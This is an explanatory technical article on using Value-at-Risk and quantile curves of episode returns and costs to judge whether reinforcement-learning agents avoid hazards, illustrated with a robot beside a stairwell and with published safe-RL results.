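# Value-at-Risk across return quantiles as a measure of whether a reinforcement-learning agent avoids hazards

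## Episodes, returns and Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a number that separates the worst outcomes of an uncertain process from the rest. Banks made it popular in the 1990s as a measure of how much money a portfolio could lose. It can also describe how badly a program trained by reinforcement learning does in its worst runs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An evaluator runs the trained program many times, records its total score on each run and sorts the scores. The VaR at level 0.05 is the score that marks off the worst 5% of runs. Plotting VaR for every level from near 0 up to 1 gives a quantile curve. Accidents should appear at the low end of this curve if the score reflects them.

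The practice has no obvious founding paper. Its ideas come from financial risk measurement, robot verification, safe reinforcement learning and distributional reinforcement learning, which models the whole distribution of returns instead of their average.

### A robot in a room with a drop

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to a door on the far side, and the shortest route runs along the edge of an open stairwell. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, calls the robot the agent and the room its environment. At each step, the agent observes some or all of the room and takes an action, which here is a short move in some direction. The policy is the rule that selects the action. Training changes the policy, which then stays fixed during evaluation.

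An episode, often called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is one run from a start state to an end state or a time limit. The robot's episode ends when it reaches the door, falls down the stairwell or takes its 200th step.

After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer has chosen to encourage some behaviour. Suppose the designer takes away 1 point per step, adds 100 for reaching the door and subtracts 50 for a fall. The return is the plain sum of the rewards over one episode, and higher is better:

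$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

A robot that reaches the door in 20 steps earns 80. One that takes 60 steps earns 40, and one that falls on its tenth step earns −60.

The designer can also count unsafe events separately from the reward. In this example, the count goes up by 1 on every step that puts a wheel within 20 centimetres of the edge. The total over the episode is the episode cost, and lower is better. A robot that drives close to the stairwell without falling can have both an excellent return and a high cost.

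The hazard is the fall itself, which the agent ought to avoid even if the reward leaves out the 50-point penalty. Whether a low return means a hazard is therefore a separate question.

### Why one policy earns many different returns

A fixed policy's returns usually vary from episode to episode. The robot may start a little further left or right, or a wheel may slip on a polished patch of floor. Many policies also sample their actions at random, so the same view of the room can lead to a left turn in one episode and a straight run in another. OpenAI includes all three sources of chance in the basic formalism. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) also lists the reward, which would be random if a noisy sensor decided whether the robot had reached the door. Without any of this randomness, every episode would be identical, the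 quantile curve would be flat, and an evaluator would learn as much from one episode as from a thousand.

The return distribution describes how likely different returns are when one fixed policy runs repeatedly under stated conditions. Retraining the robot from a different training seed (the random starting point of a training run) produces a different policy with its own return distribution.

The return distribution also depends on the stated conditions. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it describes the "intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment", as opposed to uncertainty about the environment itself. These are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with a small problem in which one transition probability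 is unknown, and each value it might take yields a different return distribution. The robot's engineer is in the same position if nobody has measured how slippery the real floor is. Running a million episodes on one simulated floor will give a precise estimate of the return distribution for that floor only.

### From the distribution to Value-at-Risk

To have numbers to work with, suppose that the robot's policy produces only four kinds of episode.

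| Episode | Return $x$ | Probability | $F(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on step 10 | −60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reaches the door in 60 steps | 40 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Reaches the door in 30 steps | 70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reaches the door in 20 steps | 80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The mean return is 70. The hazard probability, meaning the chance that an episode contains the hazard, is 0.03.

The last column holds the distribution function, the chance of a return of $x$ or less:

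$$F(x) = P(G \le x)$$

A quantile runs the same relation backwards. It starts from a probability α and finds the smallest return at which $F$ has reached it. The VaR of the return at tail level α is exactly this quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge \alpha\}$$

At most a fraction α of episodes have a return below the VaR at level α. For the robot, $F$ first reaches 0.05 at a return of 40, so the VaR at α = 0.05 is 40. For α ≤ 0.03, it is −60. The 5% figure alone reflects a slow crossing rather than a fall, because falls occur in fewer than 5% of episodes.

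With costs the bad end is the top, so the VaR of an episode cost $C$ is its (1−α)-quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : P(C \le x) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

The Value-at-Risk (VaR) of the cost at level α is the smallest value that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. Suppose the cost is the number of steps the robot spends near the edge, and that it is 0 in 80% of episodes, 3 in 14% and 8 in the remaining 6%. At α = 0.05, the probability of a cost of 3 or less is 0.94, which is below the required 0.95, so the VaR is 8.

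The quantile curve is VaR as a function of its level:

$$\alpha \mapsto \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

A plot of Value-at-Risk against α shows the returns from worst to best, each with a width equal to its probability. The robot's curve rises in steps. It is −60 until α = 0.03, 40 until 0.10, 70 until 0.40 and 80 from there to α = 1. If returns vary continuously, the curve is smooth, but it still never falls as α increases.

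Many published evaluations report a related measure, Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), which also goes by the name expected shortfall. It is the average result over the worst fraction α of episodes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it as an average of VaR over all the levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\, d\beta$$

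On the graph, this is the average height of the curve over its leftmost stretch of width α. The worst 5% of the robot's episodes consist of the 3% that end in a fall and another 2% that are slow crossings, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(G) = \frac{0.03 \times (-60) + 0.02 \times 40}{0.05} = -20$$

At α = 1 the average covers the whole curve, so CVaR equals the mean, 70. The formula also works for costs if the VaR inside the integral is the VaR of the cost. The same robot can have a VaR of 40 and a CVaR of −20 because VaR is the return at the edge of the tail and CVaR is the average return inside it.

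### Where the measure came from

Major financial firms first used VaR in the late 1980s, according to Linsmeier and Pearson's *Risk Measurement* (1996). By then, a large bank traded currencies, bonds, oil and their derivatives at many separate desks, and each desk measured risk in its own way. As Holton (2002) notes in *History of Value-at-Risk*, nobody could add the oil desk's exposure to the yen desk's. J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide system to solve this problem. Every day the trading units e-mailed in how sensitive their positions were to several hundred market factors, and the system combined these into figures for the whole bank, including a one-day 95% VaR in dollars. This was the loss that the bank expected to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. From 1990, the VaR figures went into a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting and then to the chairman.

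In October 1994 the bank gave its method away under the name RiskMetrics. Holton regards this as more a feat of publicity than a technical advance, since many firms already used similar methods. In 1996 the Basle Committee, which sets capital rules for international banks, adopted an amendment that let banks use their own VaR models, with a regulator's approval, to calculate how much capital to hold against market losses. The amendment took effect in 1998.

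Bankers wanted to know how much they could lose by the same time the next day, leaving aside the worst day in twenty. The same question applies to an agent if a frozen policy replaces the fixed portfolio, an episode replaces the trading day, and the return replaces the change in value. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A bank can't observe the same day repeatedly, so it had to model the distribution from past prices, whereas an evaluator with a simulator can run more episodes. Also, a loss in dollars is itself the harm a bank fears, while a robot's return is a score that someone designed.

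One of the older measures related to VaR that Holton describes comes from the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1952 proposed choosing investments by an upper bound on the probability that the return falls below a "catastrophic" level. Roy's measure is closer to hazard avoidance because it bounds the probability of a disaster defined in advance, whereas VaR is the outcome at a probability chosen in advance.

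### Conflicting conventions

Finance researchers usually work with losses, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail, while reinforcement-learning researchers work with returns, so the worst outcomes are in the lower tail. Conventions for the level also differ. Some researchers state the fraction of outcomes they cut off and others the fraction they keep, so "VaR at 90%" in one paper and "the 0.1-quantile" in another can be the same quantity. From here on, α is always the fraction of worst episodes, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% for both returns and costs.

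Translating a published figure takes two decisions, one about the level and one about the sign.

| Published as | Equivalent, with α as the worst fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.1-quantile of return | VaR of return at α = 0.10, same number |
| 90% VaR of loss, where loss is minus the return | VaR of return at α = 0.10, sign reversed |
| 0.9-quantile, or 90% VaR, of episode cost | VaR of cost at α = 0.10, same number |
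| 95% CVaR of loss, where loss is minus the return | CVaR of return at α = 0.05, sign reversed |
| "VaR at 90%" of return, with no formula | Undecided: it could be the 0.1-quantile or the 0.9-quantile |

A financial analyst would therefore give the robot a 95% VaR of −40. This negative loss is a gain, equivalent to a return of 40.

Poupart (2022), in lecture slides for a course at the University of Waterloo, defines VaR as the α-quantile of the return and CVaR as the average of the returns at or *above* it. This looks like the formula for losses applied to returns without reversing the direction. For the robot at α = 0.05, it gives a CVaR of about 74, whereas the average over the worst 5% of episodes is −20. Comparing 74 with the mean return of 70 reveals the error, because the average of the worst episodes can never exceed the mean. This check does not work for VaR, because a rare disaster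 with a very low return can pull the mean below the 0.05-quantile, so a correct VaR can exceed the mean.

VaR can be ambiguous when returns take only a few distinct values. At α = 0.10, the robot's $F$ is exactly 0.10 for every score from 40 up to just below 70, so any number from 40 to 70 qualifies as a quantile. The definition above picks the lowest, 40. Luo and Delage pick the highest, 70, and reversing the sign of a loss quantile also gives 70. They then assume continuous returns, for which the choice makes no difference and CVaR is the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. For the robot's worst 5% of episodes, that mean gives 10 instead of the correct −20 because it includes every slow crossing, not only the 2% of episodes that belong to the worst 5%, so the integral is a safer way to compute CVaR.

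Discounting is the only difference that can't be corrected by changing the sign or level. Much of the theory uses discounted returns, in which each reward is multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that has passed, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, the 100 points for reaching the door are worth about 82 after 20 steps and about 55 after 60, and the penalty for a late fall shrinks in the same proportion. A quantile of discounted returns therefore can't be converted into a quantile of plain sums without the rewards from the individual episodes.

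## How to compute the return distribution from evaluation episodes

Standard evaluation software discards most of the data a quantile curve needs. By default, the evaluation function described in *Evaluation Helper*, from the popular reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, runs a policy for ten episodes and outputs only the mean return and its standard deviation. The evaluator can get the ten separate returns only by setting an extra option. Even then, ten runs of the stairwell robot have about a 74% chance of including no fall.

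### From a frozen policy to a curve

1. Freeze the policy. If the software rescales observations by running averages, freeze those too.
2. Decide whether the policy samples its actions or always takes its preferred one.
3. Draw start states and layouts with random seeds that training did not use.
4. Run N episodes, each to its end state or time limit.
5. For every episode, store the undiscounted return, the episode cost, the seed and the way the episode ended.
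6. Sort the returns from lowest to highest, and sort the costs separately.
7. Read the quantiles off the sorted lists.

If $G_{(1)} \le \dots \le G_{(N)}$ are the sorted returns and $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(N)}$ the sorted costs, the last step is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_\alpha(G) = G_{(\lceil \alpha N \rceil)}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_\alpha(C) = C_{(\lceil (1-\alpha) N \rceil)}$$

The hat marks an estimate, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 episodes, the 5% VaR of the return is the fifth-lowest return, and the 5% VaR of the cost is the 95th-lowest cost. Repeating the last step for every α gives the whole curve.

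Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, followed almost the same procedure on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes with deterministic actions. Episode $i$ started from seed $1000 + i$, and they added up its rewards and costs separately until it ended. They then averaged the ten highest episode costs, which gives the CVaR at α = 0.10. The VaR at that level would be the eleventh-highest cost.

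The choice in step 2 can change the result. Most algorithms add noise to the actions during training so that the agent explores, so Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends a separate test environment. It also suggests deterministic actions because they often score better, but a better score is not the aim here. If the robot will sample its actions on the real floor, a curve from deterministic episodes describes a different policy from the one it will use. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports costs both from noisy training episodes and from 20 deterministic episodes at each checkpoint, because the two can differ appreciably.

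Gymnasium's *Env* documents a widely used programming interface for environments, in which passing an integer seed to the reset function restarts the random number generator. An evaluator who passes the same seed before every episode gets the same start state each time and, with a deterministic policy, may record the same episode a hundred times. Gymnasium advises passing a seed once at the beginning and never again. Tetteh and Fleming's numbering also works, and it lets anyone replay a single episode and gives competing policies the same hundred layouts.

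Running many copies of the environment in parallel saves time but can distort the sample. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 copies of the robot's room and keeps the first ten episodes to finish. On average three robots fall, all on step 10, before any other robot has reached the door. Falls make up about 30% of the sample instead of 3%, and the slow crossings are missing. *Evaluation*, a guide for agents trained on a changing curriculum of tasks, warns against this bias towards short episodes. The Stable-Baselines3 function avoids this bias by fixing in advance how many episodes each copy will run.

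Episodes that reach the time limit, which Gymnasium labels "truncated" rather than "terminated", belong in the sample too. Storing the label makes it possible to distinguish timeouts from falls among the low returns, since a robot that circles the room for 200 steps earns −200, far less than the −60 for a fall.

Wrappers, layers of code between the agent and the environment, may alter rewards before the evaluator records them. Some clip every reward to between −1 and 1. With clipping, a robot that falls on step 10 scores −10 and one that reaches the door in 20 steps scores −18, so the fall gets the higher return. Stable-Baselines3 recommends applying its recording wrapper, Monitor, before any other wrapper so that it records the original rewards.

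Unsafe events should be recorded separately from the reward. In Gymnasium, each step returns an `info` dictionary alongside the reward, which can hold a count of these events. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) scored their network-defence agents by the number of compromised computers, regardless of the reward used in training. Returns from different reward functions are not on a common scale, so the agents could only be compared using a separate score.

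### The quantile rule in the software

Suppose 100 episodes give one return of −90 and 99 returns of +10. By definition, the 1% VaR is −90, because exactly 1% of the episodes have a return that low. NumPy's default quantile function gives 9.0 instead.

The default rule is called "linear". It computes a position in the sorted list,

$$\text{position} = \alpha (N-1) + 1 = 0.01 \times 99 + 1 = 1.99$$

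and, if this is not a whole number, interpolates between the two nearest returns. Position 1.99 lies 99% of the way from the lowest return to the second lowest, so the result is −90 + 0.99 × 100 = 9. NumPy has over a dozen such rules, and they disagree widely on these 100 episodes.

| NumPy rule | Position in the sorted list | 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| `inverted_cdf` | 1 | −90 |
| `weibull` | 1.01 | −89 |
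| `median_unbiased` | 1.34 | −56.3 |
| `hazen` | 1.5 | −40 |
| `linear` (default) | 1.99 | 9 |
| `higher` | 1.99, rounded up to 2 | 10 |

Only `inverted_cdf` follows the definition of VaR used here. NumPy's documentation describes `median_unbiased` as probably the best choice when the distribution is unknown. It is a sensible choice when returns vary smoothly, because neighbouring returns in the sorted list are close together and the rules hardly differ. But a rare accident leaves a wide gap in the list, and interpolating across it gives returns that no episode produced.

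Running more episodes does not fix this error. With 1,000 episodes and ten failures, the position is 10.99, and the default rule again gives 9.0. The error appears when α falls at the edge of a jump in the curve. At α = 0.005, the quantile falls well within the failed episodes, and the default rule gives the correct −90 for the same 1,000 episodes. An evaluator can avoid the error by setting the method to `inverted_cdf` and, for costs, passing 1 − α instead of α.

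### Many training seeds

Researchers usually train several policies with different seeds, because the results can vary a great deal, and then have to combine the evaluations. Suppose ten seeds produce ten robots, and each robot runs for 100 episodes. Nine reach the door in 20 steps every time, and the tenth always falls on step 10.

| α | VaR of each good policy | VaR of the failing policy | VaR of all 1,000 episodes pooled | Average of the ten VaRs |
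|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | −60 | −60 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 80 | −60 | −60 | 66 |
| 0.50 | 80 | −60 | 80 | 66 |

Pooling episodes from nine robots that never fall and one that always falls gives the same curve as pooling episodes from ten robots that each fall 10% of the time. An engineer could discard the one bad robot in the first group, but every robot in the second needs more work. Pooling can also hide falls from the VaR. If the bad robot fell in only 40% of its episodes, falls would make up 4% of the pool, and the pooled 5% VaR would be 80, the same as if no robot ever fell.

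Averaging the quantiles is worse because it gives a flat line at 66, which is the curve of a robot that always reaches the door in 34 steps. No such robot exists, and the line shows no sign of a fall.

Tetteh and Fleming trained their method with five seeds on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit. The CVaR of the cost at α = 0.10 averaged 10.7 across seeds, within the budget of 25, but one of the five policies had a CVaR of 28.3. They call a method safe only if every seed is within budget, so their method failed.

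In another result, the standard deviation obscures how much the seeds differed. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, three seeds of SAC-Lagrangian, a common algorithm, had a mean CVaR of 97 and a standard deviation of 137. That is the largest standard deviation possible for three nonnegative costs with a mean of 97, and it occurs only when two of them are zero. One policy must therefore have had a tail cost of about 290 and the other two almost none. The simplest remedy is to plot one curve per seed and identify the worst.

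The environment is another source of variation. Returns from random layouts of the same task belong in one distribution because the layouts are part of the stated conditions, but a changed task needs its own distribution. In a single-seed comparison on a navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found a CVaR of the cost of 40.9 with one hazard in the arena and 176.9 with eight, so a pooled distribution would describe neither arena. Pooling returns across unrelated tasks makes even less sense, because rewards are in the tens in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks and in the thousands in their locomotion tasks.

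### Variation across time, runs and rollouts

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, turned these distinctions into a set of metrics. They separate variation over time within one training run, between training runs, and between rollouts of one finished policy. For each, they measure dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk, the severity of the lower tail, with CVaR rather than VaR.

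| Variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within a training run | Interquartile range in a sliding window, after removing the trend | CVaR of the change from one evaluation to the next; CVaR of the drop from the best score so far |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Between rollouts of one fixed policy | Interquartile range across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

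Only the last row concerns the return distribution of a fixed policy. The first row matters mainly when the agent learns while deployed, because a sudden drop in performance could then cause an accident.

For the ten robots, the interquartile range between runs is zero because the middle half of the runs are identical. The CVaR between runs at α = 0.10 is −60, which reveals the bad seed. A CVaR between runs can still miss accidents, because Chan and colleagues define the performance of a run as a mean or median. A policy that falls in 3% of its episodes has an almost normal mean and a normal median, so the falls are visible only in its individual rollouts.

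Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3, which had the best median performance, did relatively poorly on both metrics for finished policies. They also found that the pattern could change between environments, and they recommend reporting each environment separately. When they do combine environments, they rank the algorithms within each one and average the ranks, which removes differences in reward scale. Ranks are a limited measure of hazard avoidance, because the top-ranked algorithm has the mildest tail only among those compared, and that tail may still contain many accidents.

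Bates and colleagues used these metrics with more data, training 25 policies per configuration and running each for 1,000 episodes. They describe their risk metric as a CVaR across the rollouts of each trained policy, with a level of 0.05. Their formula, however, applies the CVaR to a set of mean episodic returns, which leaves out the spread between single episodes. Comparing such a figure with another paper's requires knowing whether each was computed from single-episode returns or from means.

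### Why a critic's quantiles are no substitute

Some agents have a distributional critic, a network trained to predict the distribution of their future returns, often as a fixed set of quantiles, as in the method of Dabney and colleagues. Plotting those quantiles would take much less computation than running new episodes. Tetteh and Fleming use such a critic for training but not for evaluation, and they describe risk estimates from the critic and from evaluation episodes as "related but not interchangeable".

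One difference between the predicted and measured costs is that only the predicted cost is discounted. The episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the critics discount by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an unsafe event at step 500 adds 1 to the measured cost but less than 0.01 to the cost predicted at the start of the episode.

A critic's prediction also depends on a state and usually an action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines what is predicted as the discounted reward still to come from a given state. An evaluation covers many start states, so its curve shows the quantiles of a mixture of the return distributions from those states. Averaging the predicted quantiles over start states would be the same mistake as averaging quantiles over training seeds.

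The resolution is also limited. Each of Tetteh and Fleming's critics predicts 16 quantiles, at the midpoints of 16 equal intervals, so the lowest is at 1/32, or about 3.1%. The stairwell robot falls in only 3% of episodes, so even if a critic learned these quantiles of the robot's return perfectly, the lowest would be 40, the return for a slow crossing, and none would reflect the falls.

Critics also make errors, and these spread between states because the training target for one state is the reward plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next. On unfamiliar data, the spread of the quantiles partly reflects the network's lack of training on similar data, as *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. According to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still limited understanding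 of how learned quantiles vary from sample to sample.

Researchers may also have little incentive to estimate the tail accurately. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023) observe in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* that most work on distributional reinforcement learning still aims for the highest expected return and treats the rest of the distribution as an auxiliary task. A critic can serve that purpose well even if it estimates the worst 1% of returns poorly.

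### Estimating the curve from another policy's episodes

A new policy may be too dangerous to run, for instance because it would set insulin doses for patients, but there may be a log of episodes from an older policy. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate the new policy's whole return distribution from such a log, provided the log includes the probability with which the old policy chose each action.

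Call the old policy β and the new one π. Logged episode $i$, with observations $O_t$ and actions $A_t$, gets the weight

$$\rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(A_t \mid O_t)}{\beta(A_t \mid O_t)}$$

This is the probability of the whole episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's own chances, such as a slippery patch of floor, are the same in both and cancel. The estimated distribution function adds up the weights of all logged episodes with a return of $x$ or less:

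$$\hat F_\pi(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i \, \mathbf{1}\{G_i \le x\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the return $G_i$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. As before, the VaR at level α is the smallest logged return at which $\hat F_\pi$ reaches α. Weighting the counts corrects the entire distribution, whereas earlier methods multiplied the returns by the weights, which corrects only the mean.

Suppose the robot makes one random choice, at the start, between the edge of the stairwell and the long way round. The old policy chose the edge with probability 0.1 and the new one does so with probability 0.5. The log holds 100 episodes. In 90 of them the robot took the long way and earned 40. In the other ten it took the edge, earning 80 nine times and falling once, for −60. Each long crossing gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each edge episode a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Then

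$$\hat F_\pi(-60) = 0.05, \qquad \hat F_\pi(40) = 0.55, \qquad \hat F_\pi(80) = 1$$

The 5% VaR was 40 under the old policy and is −60 under the new one. This result depends on one logged fall. Without that fall, the estimated chance of falling would have been zero.

The weights do not always sum to $n$. With 12 edge episodes in the log instead of ten, $\hat F_\pi$ would reach 1.09, which is impossible for a probability but, according to Chandak and colleagues, normal for this kind of estimator. With eight, it would reach only 0.91, leaving VaR undefined for any higher α. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ fixes both problems but introduces some bias. NumPy's `inverted_cdf`, its only quantile method that accepts weights, does this when given them. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) offers the same correction in a library for this kind of evaluation. The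 paper's printed definition of the quantile reverses the inequality, so taken literally it would always give the lowest return.

The method is unreliable when the old policy rarely takes the actions that the new one would. Chandak and colleagues assume that the old policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old robot never went near the edge, the log contains no edge episodes to weight, and the estimate includes no falls, no matter how often the robot would fall under the new policy. A deterministic old policy violates this assumption if the new policy might ever choose a different action.

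Long episodes make the estimate unreliable even if the policies are similar, because the weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose the old policy picks left or right with equal probability at every step, and the new one picks left with probability 0.6. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 10 after 60 steps and about 2,550 after 200. At 200 steps, a few episodes have nearly all the total weight, and 10,000 logged episodes give an estimate only about as precise as roughly four episodes of the new policy would.

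Chandak and colleagues tested their estimator on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a grid world, and recovered the distribution functions accurately from about 95,000 episodes. They also derived confidence limits for the whole curve. Narrowing these limits took more data for tail-dependent measures such as CVaR than for the median.

Wu and colleagues avoid the product of ratios by fitting a model of the return distribution, working backwards from the last step of the episode. They prove that the result is close to the true distribution if the log covers the states and actions the new policy would reach and each fit succeeds. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. This distance must be very small for tail quantiles to be accurate, since a model with an error of 0.03 could miss all of the stairwell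 robot's falls.

Kiyohara and colleagues think it is unwise to choose a policy using logged data alone. They describe a workflow that uses the estimates to eliminate weak candidates, then runs live tests on the few that remain.

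## What the quantile curve shows that the mean hides

### Two policies with the same mean

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two trained policies. Policy A returns +10 in 96% of its episodes and −90 in the other 4%. Policy B returns +7 in 80% of its episodes and +2 in the other 20%. Both have a mean return of 6:

$$0.96 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-90) = 6, \qquad 0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6$$

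Their quantile curves are very different.

| α | VaR of policy A | VaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −90 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 7 |

At α = 0.01, B is better by 92 points. At the other three levels A is better, by 8, 8 and 3 points. An evaluator who looked only at the 5% VaR would choose A, which loses 90 points about once in 25 episodes. A becomes better than B just above α = 0.04, where A's curve jumps from −90 to 10.

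The 5% VaR missed the stairwell robot's falls for the same reason: they happened in fewer than 5% of episodes. Detecting an accident that happens once in a thousand episodes requires the curve at α = 0.001, and estimating that point takes far more episodes.

B's curve also jumps, at α = 0.20. Its VaR is still 2 at that level, because exactly 20% of its episodes return 2 or less, and is 7 at any higher level.

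Reporting the standard deviation next to the mean would help in this case, since it is 19.6 for A and 2 for B. But the standard deviation doesn't distinguish rare, very low returns from rare, very high ones. A policy that returns +2 in 96% of episodes and +102 in the other 4% has the same mean and standard deviation as A, but it never returns less than 2.

Trained agents can differ in the same way. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a spacecraft that inspects up to four objects in orbit before its travel budget runs out. A risky inspection earns a bonus of 2.5 points if it succeeds, but it has a 15% chance of failing, which loses 8 points. Abdin checked every possible order of visits to find the policies with the highest mean return for a given variance. One of these policies had a variance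 of 20.5 and a mean of about 7.1. A learned policy had a similar variance and mean, at 20.2 and 6.7, but its VaR at α = 0.10 was +2.42, compared with −2.49 for the first policy.

The difference comes from each method's definition of variance. The enumerated policies minimise total variance, which includes differences between campaigns with valuable targets and those with poor targets. The learned planner penalises the uncertainty that remains in the current campaign, most of which comes from risky inspections.

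### Reading the shape of a curve

The area under a quantile curve is the mean return, so two different curves with the same mean must cross. If one were never below the other, it would have a higher mean.

A cliff at the left end of the curve, as in policy A, usually means a rare failure distinct from ordinary performance. The width of the low stretch is the failure rate, and the height of the cliff is how many points the agent loses when it fails. VaR at a level to the right of the cliff doesn't show it, but a CVaR far below the VaR at that level is a sign of it.

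Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, published such a case. They trained simulated robots to imitate an expert policy, using an existing method called GAIL and their own variant, RAIL, which also penalises a high CVaR of the loss. They ran 50 episodes per policy and reported both tail measures for the worst 10%. These are the results for a two-legged walker, with the signs reversed to turn losses into returns:

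| Policy | VaR of return, α = 0.10 | CVaR of return, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,403 | 2,311 |
| GAIL | 5,314 | 3,359 |
| RAIL | 5,404 | 3,940 |

RAIL and the expert have VaRs within 2% of each other, but RAIL's CVaR is 70% higher. The expert's return drops steeply somewhere in its worst 10% of episodes. The expert also has a better VaR than GAIL but a worse CVaR. The CVaR figures are rough because each covers only five of 50 episodes, but the gap between 5,403 and 2,311 is hard to explain without at least one very bad run.

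A long slope means that returns worsen gradually, perhaps because some layouts are harder than others, and no return level separates failures from normal episodes. A step in the middle of the curve, between two flatter stretches, suggests that there are two common kinds of episode.

Tetteh and Fleming plotted the costs of 200 episodes from each of two SAC-Lagrangian policies. Unlike a return curve, a cost curve is highest at the left, where the worst episodes are, and falls as α increases. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, the costs formed two separate clusters, and 85 episodes had a cost above 250, which is ten times the budget. On PointButton1, a navigation task, the costs were spread out, and only six episodes exceeded 250. The VaR of the cost is therefore above 250 at every α below 42.5% on HalfCheetah, but only at α below 3% on PointButton1. An engineer could look for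 what causes the HalfCheetah policy's high-cost cluster, but the PointButton1 policy has no such obvious target.

Pooling several policies can also produce a step in the quantile curve. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) includes full return distributions for agents that learned to control HalfCheetah from recorded data. Each histogram combines 30 to 60 episodes from three training seeds. Returns for the paper's own agent were concentrated in a high band, with a CVaR of about 4,700 at α = 0.10. Returns for ORAAC, an older risk-averse method, had several peaks, with occasional episodes near or below zero. Because the seeds are pooled, the histogram can't show whether these low episodes came from all three ORAAC policies or from one.

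Two other methods in the same comparison had returns near zero throughout, so their curves would be almost flat. A flat curve is a sign of consistency but not of competence, because a robot that never leaves its starting point may have an excellent worst case.

An evaluator can also read the curve in reverse, from a chosen return to the share of episodes at or below it. In Abdin's plotted distributions, from 12,000 evaluations per policy, 12.9% of campaigns ended with a negative total under the planner trained for the highest mean, and 7.5% did under the most cautious planner, so their quantile curves cross zero at α = 0.129 and α = 0.075. A campaign can include a failed inspection without ending with a negative total, because other successful inspections can make up for the loss of 8 points.

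### Curves that cross and curves that do not

When two policies' quantile curves cross, the choice between them depends on how much ordinary performance to give up for a better lower tail. Abdin's cautious planner had a mean return about a quarter lower, mostly because its best campaigns scored less, but its worst campaign scored −14.8 instead of −22.6.

*Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012) gives an early example of returns at several quantile levels in a grid world. The agent walks from a start to a goal on an 18-cell grid beside a cliff. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1, so walking along the edge is risky. Reaching the goal earns 12 points and returns the agent to the start. Stepping over the cliff incurs a random penalty that averages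 10 points and leaves the agent where it was. Because the walk never ends, the returns are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step and are not comparable with undiscounted sums.

Morimura and colleagues trained agents to maximise the mean, the worst case or a chosen quantile of their return. The quantile agents estimated their return distribution by assuming it had a particular form, such as a Gaussian or the fatter-tailed Laplace. The table shows some of the results, averaged over repeated trials.

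| What the agent maximised | Mean | VaR, 1% | VaR, 10% | VaR, 30% | VaR, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.75 | −13.58 | 6.20 | 11.27 | 13.77 |
| Median, assuming Laplace | 13.26 | −24.50 | 4.02 | 11.74 | 15.03 |
| 10% quantile, assuming Gaussian | 10.00 | 2.50 | 6.58 | 8.76 | 10.19 |
| 10% quantile, assuming Laplace | 13.06 | −19.56 | 5.00 | 11.56 | 14.53 |
| Worst case | −0.09 | −3.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

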